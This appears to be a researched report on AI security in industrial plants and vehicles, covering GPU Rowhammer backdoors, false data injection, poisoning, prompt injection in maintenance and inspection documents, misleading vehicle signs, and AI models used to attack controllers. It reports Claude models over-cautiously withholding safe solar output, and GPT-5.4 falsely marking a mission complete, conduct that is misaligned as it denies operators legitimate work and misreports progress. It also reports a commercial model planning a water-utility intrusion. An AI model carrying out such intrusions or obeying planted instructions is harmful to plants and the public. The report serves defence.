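| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Off | Ruins a model on the same GPU |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Off | Root access to a host without an active IOMMU |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Off | Root access to the host, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Off | Read and write access to all memory of a host without an active IOMMU |
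| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 (ECC off) | On in the final attacks | Repeated crashes and root access to the host |

Before GPUThor, NVIDIA advised owners worried about Rowhammer to switch on ECC. It issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, told its members that the notice covers NVIDIA's GPUs and its combined chips, and that GPUThor has no CVE number. A plant that looks for security problems only by CVE number would therefore miss GPUThor, as device makers missed the unannounced Nucleus fixes.

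### Edge computers with shared memory

The A6000 has its own memory chips. In many smaller computers, including a lot of industrial PCs, the GPU is built into the main processor and shares its memory chips. This saves money and avoids copying the model, but any program that can disturb the processor's memory can also damage the model the GPU uses.

In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) tested this on an Intel Core i7-8700 with built-in graphics and DDR4 memory. They planted a backdoor rather than ruining the model. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. Across three image-recognition models, each in two number formats, the backdoor worked on 88.9% of images with the pattern, and the models averaged 86.3% accuracy on normal images.

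A backdoored crack detector would be harder to notice than a ruined one, since it would still reject most cracked parts and pass only those carrying the pattern. However, the attack is demanding, because the attacker needs a program on the same computer, a copy of the model, a detailed map of the weak cells in that computer's memory, and the ability to pause the victim's program at the right moments. A program with that much access to an inspection PC may have simpler ways to change the inspection results.

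NVIDIA's Jetson modules also share memory between processor and GPU, but they use different memory chips from the Intel computer, so the BridgeHammer results don't show whether they are vulnerable.

### Flips outside the model

A bit flip can also disrupt an AI service without touching the weights or the GPU's memory. In *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single flip hit the code on the main processor that controls how the GPU runs a language model. Depending on the bit, the model wrote gibberish or gave exactly the right answer 97 to 125 times more slowly. At that rate, a two-second answer would take more than three minutes. A monitor that checks only whether answers are correct would miss the slowdown, and an operator waiting for advice during a fault would have to decide without it.

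A language-model server such as vLLM also keeps a table of where in memory it has stored each user's conversation. In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) found that a flip in this table can mix up two users' conversations. One user may then receive another's information, or an answer shaped by text the attacker supplied. They tested the second effect on 248 medical scenarios. Depending on the model, between 5.2% and 41.1% of the answers recommended less urgent care than before while still seeming to fit the question. vLLM's developers confirmed the flaw in September 2026 and proposed a patch that checks whether each entry belongs to the right user.

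In the same way, a maintenance assistant shared by several plants could answer a question about one turbine with the history of another. Like BridgeHammer, both attacks need a program on the machine that runs the service, and BlockJack matters only when several users share a server.

### Errors without an attacker

Bits also flip by accident. High-energy particles, many of them from cosmic rays, can disturb a cell or a circuit, and so can changes in temperature or voltage. Such a fault usually leaves no lasting damage, but a circuit worn by age may keep producing errors in the same place.

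The most dangerous effect of a bit flip is silent data corruption, in which a computer produces a wrong result without warning. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* by flipping bits in the values that an NVIDIA A100 was processing while it ran six fairly small language models. They ran each model 4,000 times. With one random flip, 21.7% of runs on average crashed or gave a different answer. With eight flips, 85.6% did, and most of these runs crashed.

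The position of the flipped bit mattered as much as it did in the GPUHammer tests. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit value produced a silent wrong answer in up to 24% of runs, while flips in the lowest bits did so in fewer than 1%. In one case the researchers traced, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37. Numerical errors of this kind caused 89% of the silent failures they examined, and wrong memory addresses caused the rest. The figures somewhat overstate the practical harm because the researchers counted any difference in the output text, even one that might not matter to a reader.

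The harm a bit flip causes in a vehicle or plant depends largely on how long the error lasts. A flip that disturbs one calculation in a car's camera system may spoil a single image. The next image arrives a fraction of a second later, and software that compares successive images may ignore the bad one. If the flip hits a stored weight, the car runs every image through the damaged model until it reloads the weights. A factory's inspection server may run for weeks without a restart, so a damaged model could pass cracked parts for that long.

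Rare errors also add up across a fleet. Suppose each of 10,000 vehicles has one accidental bit flip in ten years, and 1% of the flips silently change what the vehicle's AI reports. The fleet would have ten such cases a year. The real number could be much higher or lower, because fault-injection studies measure the effects of flips, not how often they occur.

ECC handles accidental bit flips much better than attacks. Accidental flips are rare and scattered, so two seldom occur in the same block before the hardware has corrected the first, although one particle can disturb several cells at once. But ECC in the memory chips does not detect errors in the arithmetic circuits, which may make a result wrong before the GPU stores it.

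### Who can run code on the GPU

All the attacks on graphics cards require the attacker to run their own program on the GPU. An attacker can easily do this on a cloud server where several customers rent the same GPU. On a computer that runs only a plant's own inspection model, the attacker first has to break in, for example through a flaw in the inference server or in a third-party software package.

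Rowhammer could still help that intruder. Lin and colleagues designed GPUBreach to give a program with few rights full control of a machine with a single owner. If the plant runs its inference server under a restricted account, the attack could remove that restriction. But the intruder could already tamper with the verdicts of any model running under that account, and could usually gain further rights faster through an unpatched driver or a reused password than by spending days searching for suitable memory cells.

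For most dedicated edge devices, deliberate bit flips are therefore a minor risk compared with the software flaws that let an attacker in. They deserve more attention when a utility or manufacturer runs its models in a shared cloud, or lets contractors run their own programs on a GPU that the plant also uses. Researchers carried out all the attacks described here on machines they owned or rented.

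### Defences

The most effective measure for a plant is to keep untrusted programs off any GPU that its operations depend on. A cloud customer can do this by renting a whole GPU instead of a time slot on a shared one. Some NVIDIA cards can also be split into partitions with separate memory channels, a feature called Multi-Instance GPU. Lin and colleagues write that partitioning prevents the attack on another customer's model demonstrated in GPUHammer, because the two customers' data no longer share a memory bank. The GPUBreach paper lists the effect of partitioning on its own attack as unknown, so a separate GPU is the safer choice.

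ECC is still worth switching on, even though GPUThor defeated it. It stops the four earlier attacks, makes the fifth much slower and corrects most accidental flips. On the A6000, it is off by default, takes up about 6% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off. A plant that rents GPUs should ask about the setting, and it can check any cards it owns. Engineers need to test whether a camera system that has to judge a part within a fixed time still keeps up when ECC slows its model.

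Switching on the IOMMU blocks the GPU's direct route to the host's memory. This would have stopped GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching the host, but not GPUBreach. An operator has to do little more than change a setting and test the machine afterwards.

ECC also makes hammering visible, because NVIDIA cards count the errors they correct. On a card that normally reports almost none, a sudden rise points to an attack or to failing memory, and both call for action. Lin and colleagues warn that the card's record of replaced memory rows includes only errors that ECC detected as uncorrectable, so a silent triple flip does not appear there. They also warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. An alarm should therefore go off at the first unusual rise.

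When a plant buys new hardware, it can choose cards on which researchers have tried and failed to cause flips. These include the A100 and A30, which use stacked memory called HBM, and several cards of the Ada generation. Memory type alone does not determine whether flips occur, since a laptop version of the RTX 3080 showed none even though it uses GDDR6, like the A6000. A card without observed flips may have stronger cells, a better built-in defence, or error correction inside the memory chip that hides single flips. A negative test shows only that the known methods failed on that card. The number of flips on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold between GPUHammer and GPUThor, and according to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's 2025 notice said that several newer generations might be affected.

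Integrity checks can catch damage that gets past the hardware. When the software loads the model, it calculates a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights. It repeats the calculation at intervals and reloads the model from a protected copy if the result has changed. This detects flipped weights whatever the cause, even when they create a backdoor that leaves normal accuracy almost unchanged. If the check runs every ten minutes, a damaged model can give wrong results for up to ten minutes, but more frequent checks take computing time away from the model.

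A checksum of the weights also doesn't detect flips elsewhere. In one GPUBreach experiment, the attackers changed a single instruction in a mathematical library on the GPU and cut a model's accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without altering any weight. JITterFlip got past two defences designed for language models. Testing the inspection model every hour on a few reference images with known answers would reveal the changed library, and timing those runs would reveal a severe slowdown. Neither test would reliably find a backdoor triggered only by a secret pattern, so a plant needs both the checksum and the reference images. It also needs limits on the AI's output that don't depend on the same computer.

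Only new hardware can remove the cause of bit flips. Memory makers have standardised a method that counts how often each row is activated and triggers extra refreshes before bits in neighbouring rows can flip. GPUs could also use stronger error-correcting codes that fix several flips at once, but these would take up more memory and reduce speed further. Because plants replace equipment slowly, many will depend on the other measures long after such chips become available.

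## How a compromised AI component reaches the physical process

A software flaw, a bit flip or a stolen password can put an AI component under an attacker's control or make it give wrong answers. How much harm follows depends on what other machines and people accept from the component. The harm can reach the physical process by four routes.

| Route | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | The AI sends a PLC a set point that is too high | Permission to write to the controller |
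| Advice | It recommends running a worn pump for another month | An operator who follows the recommendation |
| Alarms | It misses a leak, or reports one that doesn't exist | Staff who rely on its alarms |
| Network access | An intruder uses passwords stored on the AI computer to log in elsewhere | Accounts and connections that reach further than the AI needs |

A dangerous command can look normal. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a tampered work order that tells an AI agent to disconnect a heavily loaded power line. The command has the right format, but disconnecting the line shifts power to other lines and may overload them. Rafy tested 421 unsafe commands on a simulated grid with 14 connection points. A format check alone let all of them through, and a filter for suspicious wording let 210 through. A program that calculated each command's effect on the grid stopped them all, as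 long as its model of the grid was accurate. The commands came from a random generator rather than a language model, so the results compare the checks but don't show how often a real agent would issue unsafe commands.

False alarms can stop a process that is running normally. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, warn in their joint guidance that false alarms also distract operators, who may then make mistakes. A missing alarm does harm only if something else goes wrong, so an attacker would have to cause another fault or wait for one.

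An intruder can use the AI computer's network access without tampering with the model. The computer may hold a login for the historian, a key for the cloud service that supplies new models and an account for the vendor's technicians. Microsoft has seen intruders steal such passwords and keys from AI gateways outside industrial settings. The joint guidance recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI computer needs no permanent connection into that network.

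### A model that schedules a battery

Suppose a 10-megawatt (MW) grid battery can store 20 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough for two hours at full power. Every 15 minutes, a model decides whether to charge or discharge it, using forecasts of electricity prices, demand and weather, plus the battery's current charge. The model is allowed to read these inputs and write only one number, the power set point, which ranges from 10 MW of charging to 10 MW of discharging.

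A separate battery management system carries out the command. *From Balance to Breach* (Öhrström, Oscarsson and colleagues, 2025) describes this device as the on-site intelligence that keeps the charge within a set range and prevents overheating. In the example, it stops charging at 90% and discharging at 10%, which leaves 16 MWh usable.

| Wrong output | In advisory use | In closed-loop control | Existing limit |
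|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge at 50 MW | The operator sees an impossible number | The battery delivers 10 MW at most | Rated power of the electronics |
| Keep charging a hot battery | The operator may check the temperature | Charging continues until the battery reaches its temperature limit | Battery management system |
| Sell all the energy at 3 a.m. | The operator may notice the low price | The battery is empty in the evening | None on the timing; discharging stops at 10% |
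| Switch between full charging and full discharging every few seconds | No operator would carry this out | The power swings by 20 MW each time | A limit on how fast the set point may change, if the site has one |

The management system protects the battery from damage, but it accepts any schedule within its limits. If electricity costs €20 per MWh at night and €120 in the evening, selling 16 MWh at night instead of in the evening loses the owner €1,600. The consequences are worse if the owner has promised the energy to the grid operator as a reserve.

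The limits also have to be protected from changes made through the AI computer. Manufacturers often maintain batteries remotely, and Öhrström and colleagues include remote access points for firmware upgrades on both the management system and the frequency meter. An intruder who reaches the management system's access point from the AI computer may be able to change the limits.

An attacker can falsify a model's inputs instead of taking over the model. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) tested this on simulated factories that can store their product and so shift their electricity use much as a battery does. A neural network forecast German electricity prices, and a second program planned production for the cheapest hours. The researchers altered the wind, solar and demand data that the network used. Changes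 small enough for a person to overlook left about 90% of the savings from flexible operation. Larger changes could wipe out the savings but were easier to spot.

The false prices changed which schedule looked cheapest, but not the limits on power and storage. The most financially damaging attack made expensive hours look cheap. Another attack caused forecasting errors two to three times as large but did much less financial damage, because it tended to raise or lower the whole day's prices together and so hardly changed which hours looked cheapest.

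### False measurements that agree with each other

False data injection means replacing real measurements with false ones so that a controller or operator makes the wrong decision. Many control systems check whether their measurements agree, but a careful attacker can falsify several at once so that they still do.

Suppose the water tank from the first section has a floor area of 10 square metres. Five cubic metres of water flow in each hour and three flow out, so the level rises by 200 mm an hour. If an attacker makes the level sensor report a steady 2,000 mm, the reading contradicts the flow meters, which show that the tank is filling. But if the attacker also changes the inflow reading to three cubic metres, all three measurements agree. The water rises from 2,000 mm to 3,000 mm in five hours, and only the safety system's separate sensor can detect it.

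Local power grids are especially vulnerable to false readings because they have few other meters to check them against. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated a local grid with 26 solar installations. An AI agent or other program requested permission to let some of them feed in more power, which raises the voltage. Before approving a request, a physics-based check estimated the grid's state from the available measurements and calculated whether the voltage would stay within 5% of normal. All 1,654 requests were deliberately close to this limit.

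The check approved 3% of the unsafe requests when its data was correct and 95% when an attacker falsified all the readings from the solar vendor's cloud service. The largest change to any reported solar voltage was typically only about half a percent. When the attacker controlled only the readings from the installations making the request, the check approved 39%, because the false values conflicted with other data more often.

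Asking the vendor's cloud for the readings again hardly helped, since the attacker could send the same false values. Xia then compared the predicted voltage with four readings from customers' electricity meters, which the attacker could not change. This comparison, combined with a small trial step before the full change, reduced unsafe approvals to about 3%, but the stricter check also rejected 22% of safe requests. Attackers who designed their false data around the new check got 20% through, even after Xia had closed a larger gap in it.

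False measurements can do more lasting damage than false commands. In the battery simulations by Öhrström and colleagues, a constant error in the commands disturbed the grid only briefly, because the effect appeared in the next frequency readings and the controller compensated. It could not compensate for a constant error in the frequency readings. The controller also failed to respond to rising demand when the attacker replayed measurements recorded while demand was falling.

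### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the data a model learns from. Suppose a pump's vibration averages 2.0 mm per second, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.2. A simple anomaly detector learns both numbers from the historian and raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or 2.6 mm per second.

Before the next training run, the attacker replaces one in ten stored readings with values around 3.0. The average rises to 2.1 and the standard deviation to about 0.36, so the new alarm threshold is

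2.1 + 3 × 0.36 ≈ 3.2 mm per second.

A damaged pump vibrating at 3.0 no longer sets off the alarm. The false data continues to affect the model after the plant removes the intruder, until someone deletes it from the historical readings and retrains the model. Poisoning is slower than falsifying live readings, though, because the attacker needs access before training and has to predict what the model will learn. Staff who look at the stored readings may also notice a cluster of high values that no maintenance record explains.

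### Instructions hidden in documents and logs

A language model receives both its task and its documents as text, and it can follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection. At an industrial site, the document might be a supplier's data sheet, a technician's note or a sensor log.

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested the effect of planted instructions on five models doing six office tasks in industry, including writing maintenance work orders and quality-inspection reports. They used realistic but invented documents. In 3,000 trials with planted instructions, 65.1% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 57.0% when the instruction was hidden in the source document and 73.2% when it came at the end of the user's request.

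Instructions to change a fact worked best, with a 97% success rate in maintenance work orders. Instructions to leave something out succeeded in 27% of the maintenance trials and 78% of the quality-inspection trials. Omitting a defect from an inspection report is a form of missing alarm, and it can be hard to notice because the rest of the report is correct.

The average is a poor guide to current models because three of the five were small open models, each with an attack success rate above 83%, and a fourth was GPT-4o from 2024. The most resistant, a Claude Sonnet model, followed 10.7% of the instructions overall but 45% of those that changed a fact. Such instructions resemble ordinary corrections, which a useful assistant should accept.

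Xia tested three newer Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) in the solar experiment. They could consult the grid estimate and read customers' meters before deciding on a request. In tests with false data, a simple program that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request. The Claude models usually read the meters without being told to, noticed the discrepancy and caused no violation. Xia then added a note from the company managing the solar installations saying that verification was unnecessary. With the note, Haiku approved 2 of 29 unsafe requests, Sonnet 1 and Opus none.

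Because of this caution, the models released only 68% to 76% of the solar power they could safely have released, even with correct data and no attack. The experiment used one grid and a single note, so a more persistent attacker might do better. The results still suggest that a capable agent with access to independent measurements is much harder to mislead than one that only summarises documents.

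### Misleading a vehicle's perception

A vehicle relies on sensors to perceive its surroundings, so an attacker can influence it without entering its network. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed printed signs in front of a small robotic vehicle that used GPT-4o to decide whether to drive on while another robot blocked the way. Without a sign, the model chose to proceed in about 4% of the images. With a sign such as "PROCEED ONWARD", it chose to proceed in 88% when the sign was on the other robot and 93% when the sign stood to the side. In one case, the model identified a collision risk but still advised moving forward because of the sign.

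Telling the model to ignore all text could make it miss real road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving model that followed a billboard reading "TURN RIGHT" but ignored a genuine "Road Closed" sign.

Older attacks on traffic-sign recognition have worked less well on commercial cars than in the original studies. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put specially printed stickers on stop and speed-limit signs to hide them from four commercial car models. Only 2 of 30 test combinations worked (6.7%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original studies. This is probably because the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it, so the sticker has to work throughout the approach. The same memory could make a fake sign more effective, because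 the car only has to detect it once.

Other attacks exploit laser scanners or radio messages. In simulations for *MirrorGuard* (2026), a mirror produced reflections that a self-driving car's laser scanner registered as another vehicle. The car stopped for this nonexistent vehicle, and the car behind hit it in every attack run. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) simulated cars that adjust their speed to radio messages from the vehicles ahead. A stationary car reported a false speed, and the car behind accelerated and hit it at about 24 km/h. In both simulations, the driving software worked as designed but received false information.

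### When the process changes

A model can also become unreliable without an attacker, through drift, which is the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data. Drift can happen when a factory changes its raw material, replaces a sensor or runs a machine at a new speed.

The 20 MWh battery also ages. If it can store only 17 MWh after several years, the usable range between 10% and 90% shrinks from 16 to 13.6 MWh. A model that still uses the 16 MWh figure will overestimate the available energy by 2.4 MWh, and at full power the battery will stop about 14 minutes early. The management system prevents damage, but the grid operator does not receive all the energy it was promised.

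A safety check can also fail when its information about the grid is outdated or wrong. When Rafy assumed that the real power lines could carry 20% less than the grid model stated, the check accepted 30% of the unsafe commands. In Xia's simulations, the check approved 42% of unsafe requests when a solar installation was recorded on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, with no attacker involved. Both experiments tested the effects of errors in a grid model or its records, not the gradual decline of a trained AI model.

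A large error may be easier to catch. When the records in Xia's study listed the wrong position for a switch, the test for inconsistent data prevented every unsafe approval. It also blocked every safe request until someone corrected the records, so the error led to lost output rather than a voltage violation.

Regular retraining can correct drift, but each round can also introduce poisoned data. Retraining on recent readings may also teach the model to treat a slowly failing pump as normal.

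### Operators who stop checking

Advisory use is safer than closed-loop control only if the operator checks the advice. If a model makes one serious error in 1,000 recommendations and an operator reviews 20 a day, the operator will see an error about once every 50 working days. After weeks of correct advice, careful checking can seem like wasted time.

The joint guidance warns that operators may miss safety information when the AI misses it, but gives no measurements. Some of the best-known evidence comes from aviation research. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments during a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice even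 though their instruments contradicted it.

Students in a laboratory aren't trained control-room staff, and the aid was much simpler than current AI. But experienced airline pilots made similar mistakes in simulator studies, so training alone probably doesn't solve the problem. The exact percentages can't be assumed to hold in a power station, where staff may have more time, more colleagues and different alarms.

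Overreliance on AI also makes recovery harder. The joint guidance notes that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Some water utilities needed such skills in July 2026, when they ran plants by hand.

### One supplier with access to many sites

Few plants build and maintain their own AI. A vendor may log in remotely to fix the model, run it in its own cloud or install updates automatically. Each arrangement saves work for the plant but gives one vendor a path into many sites.

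Öhrström and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker takes over a battery vendor's servers and decides when customers' batteries charge and discharge. Switching one 10 MW battery from full charging to full discharging would change the grid's balance by 20 MW, which would barely affect a large grid. Switching 150 of them at once would change it by 3 GW, the largest imbalance that continental Europe's fastest reserves are sized to handle, even though each battery could stay within its own limits.

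Researchers have found weaknesses that could allow such access. Xia cites 46 vulnerabilities, disclosed in 2025, in the solar inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors. Attackers could use them to take over whole fleets of inverters. That finding concerns solar equipment, but batteries also connect to the grid through inverters, and their owners often use similar cloud services.

Automatic updates carry a related risk even when nobody attacks the vendor, as the CrowdStrike failure showed. An AI update can be harder to judge than an ordinary update because the program may run normally while the new model gives different answers. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the plant's operators may not know that it has changed. The joint guidance advises operators to negotiate control over when AI features are on, and to ask whether the product can work without a constant connection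 to the vendor.

The supplier may also go out of business. Lee expects a downturn in the AI industry at some point and warns that an AI application or its data could become unavailable overnight. If a battery's scheduling model ran only in the cloud of a vendor that went bankrupt, the battery would still have its temperature and charge limits, but someone at the site would have to decide when to charge it.

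## How attackers use AI against control systems

Attackers can use AI even against a plant that uses none. A language model can write a script or read a controller's manual, and an AI agent can carry out many such steps in sequence without a person directing each one. Two cases from 2026 show how attackers have used these tools. Models have done considerably more in laboratory tests, but most of those tests had no active defenders.

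### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published in August as advisory AA26-231A, concerns a family of controllers used in factories and in energy and water systems. The agencies report that attackers use internet scanning services to find exposed controllers, then run AI-generated scripts against them. The scripts use a freely available software library to read and change a controller's memory and control program, and the attackers disguise them as ordinary monitoring tools. The targets range from the old S7-200 to the S7-1500, including versions built for safety functions.

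The attackers get into systems that have no proper login, and their scripts can also exploit publicly known vulnerabilities, so these attacks don't require a new flaw.

The agencies saw the attackers read and write data on controllers, and they think the attackers were probably preparing for later disruption. They report no disruption so far. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University describes the activity as scouting, development and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

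The advisory says AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts, but gives no figures. A competent programmer could write a similar script by hand with the same library. So although the advisory is good evidence that attackers use AI against controllers, it is much weaker evidence of how much they depend on it.

### The water utility in Monterrey

More is known about what the AI did in the other case, because the security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. The unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses the part of the campaign that concerns Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

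The attacker used two commercial products. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. Claude kept revising it as parts failed. A separate program for controlling hacked computers went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

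The attacker had entered the utility's office network in January and showed no meaningful knowledge of OT. The attacker asked Claude to explore the network, and Claude found a server that passes data between the plant and the office. It identified the server as a possible route to the control systems and rated it a valuable target. It then studied the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them in bulk. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT network.

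Dragos estimates that Claude identified the server within hours of gaining access to the office network, a job that takes a person considerably longer. This left the utility less time to notice the intruder before the login attempts began. The AI also changed the intruder's aim. The intruder had no stated interest in pumps but ended up trying to break into the system that monitors them.

Evidence this detailed is rare because investigators usually recover an attacker's tools but not the conversations that produced them, and they cannot reliably tell from a script who or what wrote it. US officials also reported an AI-generated script in the July 2026 attacks on water utilities, but nobody knows how many other intrusions have involved AI.

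### From access to physical damage

An attacker who reaches a controller still has to work out which of the thousands of values in its memory to change to open a valve. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested in *PLCBench* whether AI agents can do this alone. They connected four real PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulated tanks and heating processes. The agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, live readings from it and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank more than 85% full for 30 seconds. It had to find out which protocol the controller used and what each value in the controller's memory did. Each run lasted at most an hour and 100 actions.

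Five models made 48 attempts each.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's communication service | 191 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Of the 75 successes, GPT 5.5 achieved 38. The other four models had between 5 and 15 each.

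Most failures came at the first or last step of this sequence. In 98 runs the agent never read any data, usually because it could not work out how to communicate with the Beckhoff or Mitsubishi controller. Agents that could read data could almost always write it too, because the laboratory controllers were set up to accept changes. In another 62 runs the agent changed a relevant value but did not reach the goal, often because the control logic counteracted the change. In the single-tank task, the protective logic acted only at 90%, above the 85% target, and the agent held the level for long enough in 25 of the 34 runs where it changed a relevant value. With four connected tanks, it did so in only 11 of 33 such runs.

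The Siemens controller in the study was an S7-300, one of the series named in the US advisory. The AI models read data from it in all 60 runs, and GPT 5.5 reached the harmful goal in all 12 of its attempts. Someone who already has read and write access to an exposed S7-300 may therefore not need a process engineer to cause harm with it.

The conditions favoured the agents. The study had no operator who might notice a rising level and intervene, and it did not test whether real equipment would break. In a comparison on three of the tasks, more detailed process data also raised the agents' success rate after a relevant change, from 44% to 64%. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues counted a model's refusal to take part as a failure, so their figures reflect willingness as well as ability, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT 5.5.

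Success rates can look higher when a test requires only a plan, not its execution. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports on an October test by Frenos, which sells security software for industrial networks. Frenos gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to assemble the steps of an attack. The test included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded in about 90% of their attempts. Three others that Frenos also considers frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32%, and the best American model with freely downloadable weights succeeded in 5%.

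Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker ones lacked the ability, refused to help or were poorly suited to the test set-up. It also did not run any of the plans. A plan can include "read the controller's memory" as a single line, but 98 of the 240 *PLCBench* runs failed at that step. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that the set-up was simple and that better tools could improve the results.

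Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, reports that models in tests by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, breached control networks and manipulated physical equipment in just over 16 minutes. At the Polish heat plant, staff began recovery work about half an hour after the attackers stopped its controllers. Without a success rate, the time from the tests does not show how likely such an attack is, but it suggests that a plant cannot count on detecting one while it is under way.

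### Running code on a controller

The attacks so far use a controller's normal functions. Running an attacker's own code on the device is harder, and in September 2026 Forescout tested whether AI makes it easier. Forescout already had a working attack for one WAGO controller, based on the Nucleus username flaw. It asked Claude to adapt the attack to a second WAGO controller and gave it that controller's firmware and a real device for testing.

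Claude crashed the second controller without great difficulty, but getting the controller to run chosen code took much longer. Claude pursued false leads and, in one session, produced an attack that did not work. It made progress after the team switched to a stronger version of Claude and a researcher pointed it to the relevant code and helped it interpret the firmware. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in AI fees. Claude then took only 12 minutes to write two small programs that made the controller send network messages.

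Forescout next asked for a program that would give lasting remote control of the device. While trying to write it, Claude wrote to a part of memory that holds permanent data and destroyed the controller. An attacker who wanted hidden access would have lost it, but a plant would still have had to replace the controller.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI. The AI fees matter less than the expert's time. Suppose an attacker wants to adapt one attack to 20 controller models, and each needs three days from a specialist who costs $1,000 a day. The AI fees come to about $10,700 and the specialist to $60,000. Making the AI ten times cheaper would cut the total by 14%, while an AI that needed no specialist would cut it by 85% at the current AI price.

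The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, although stronger models existed by then. Repeating it with a current model and no human help would show much better how close attackers are to carrying out such attacks with AI alone.

*APIOT* (ElZemity, Arief and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher success on easier targets. The targets were simple devices such as sensors and small controllers, which have no conventional operating system and therefore no command line or files for an intruder to use. An agent had to find the devices on a network and disable them, usually by crashing them, then add a protective measure and check that it worked.

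The agent completed 63 of 70 missions in the main test, typically in three to nine minutes. All seven failures occurred in one network layout, where the agent crashed one device and then stalled before reaching the next. In a comparison of five models, 128 of 150 missions succeeded. GPT-5.4 failed the hardest task all ten times because it marked the mission complete after two or three steps.

ElZemity and colleagues conclude that a lack of expertise is no longer a barrier to attacking such devices, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They emulated the devices in software and deliberately left weaknesses in them, and the study did not cover keeping access or gaining further rights. They leave open whether the results carry over to real products. Forescout's experience with a real controller does agree with theirs on one point, which is that crashing a vulnerable device is now fairly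 easy for an AI, while taking control of it is still hard.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the models have to break into. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose by a similar amount each time a model had several times more computing power for an attempt, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker whose AI fails may therefore succeed by giving it more computing power.

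AISI later added a harder corporate network called Zero Energy.

| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (corporate, 32 steps) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial, 7 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened corporate) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |
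| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 12 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The latest public result for the industrial range, Cooling Tower, appears to date from May 2026. No model had completed it before then, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Cooling Tower has far fewer steps than The Last Ones, yet models took longer to beat it, so the number of steps in an attack is a poor guide to its difficulty. The three successes in ten predate both Astra models, and current models would probably do better, given how quickly results on the corporate ranges have improved.

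Despite its name, Zero Energy is an office network with no industrial equipment. The network's designers reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in, so a model had to find one, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's only incomplete run to an unrelated technical fault.

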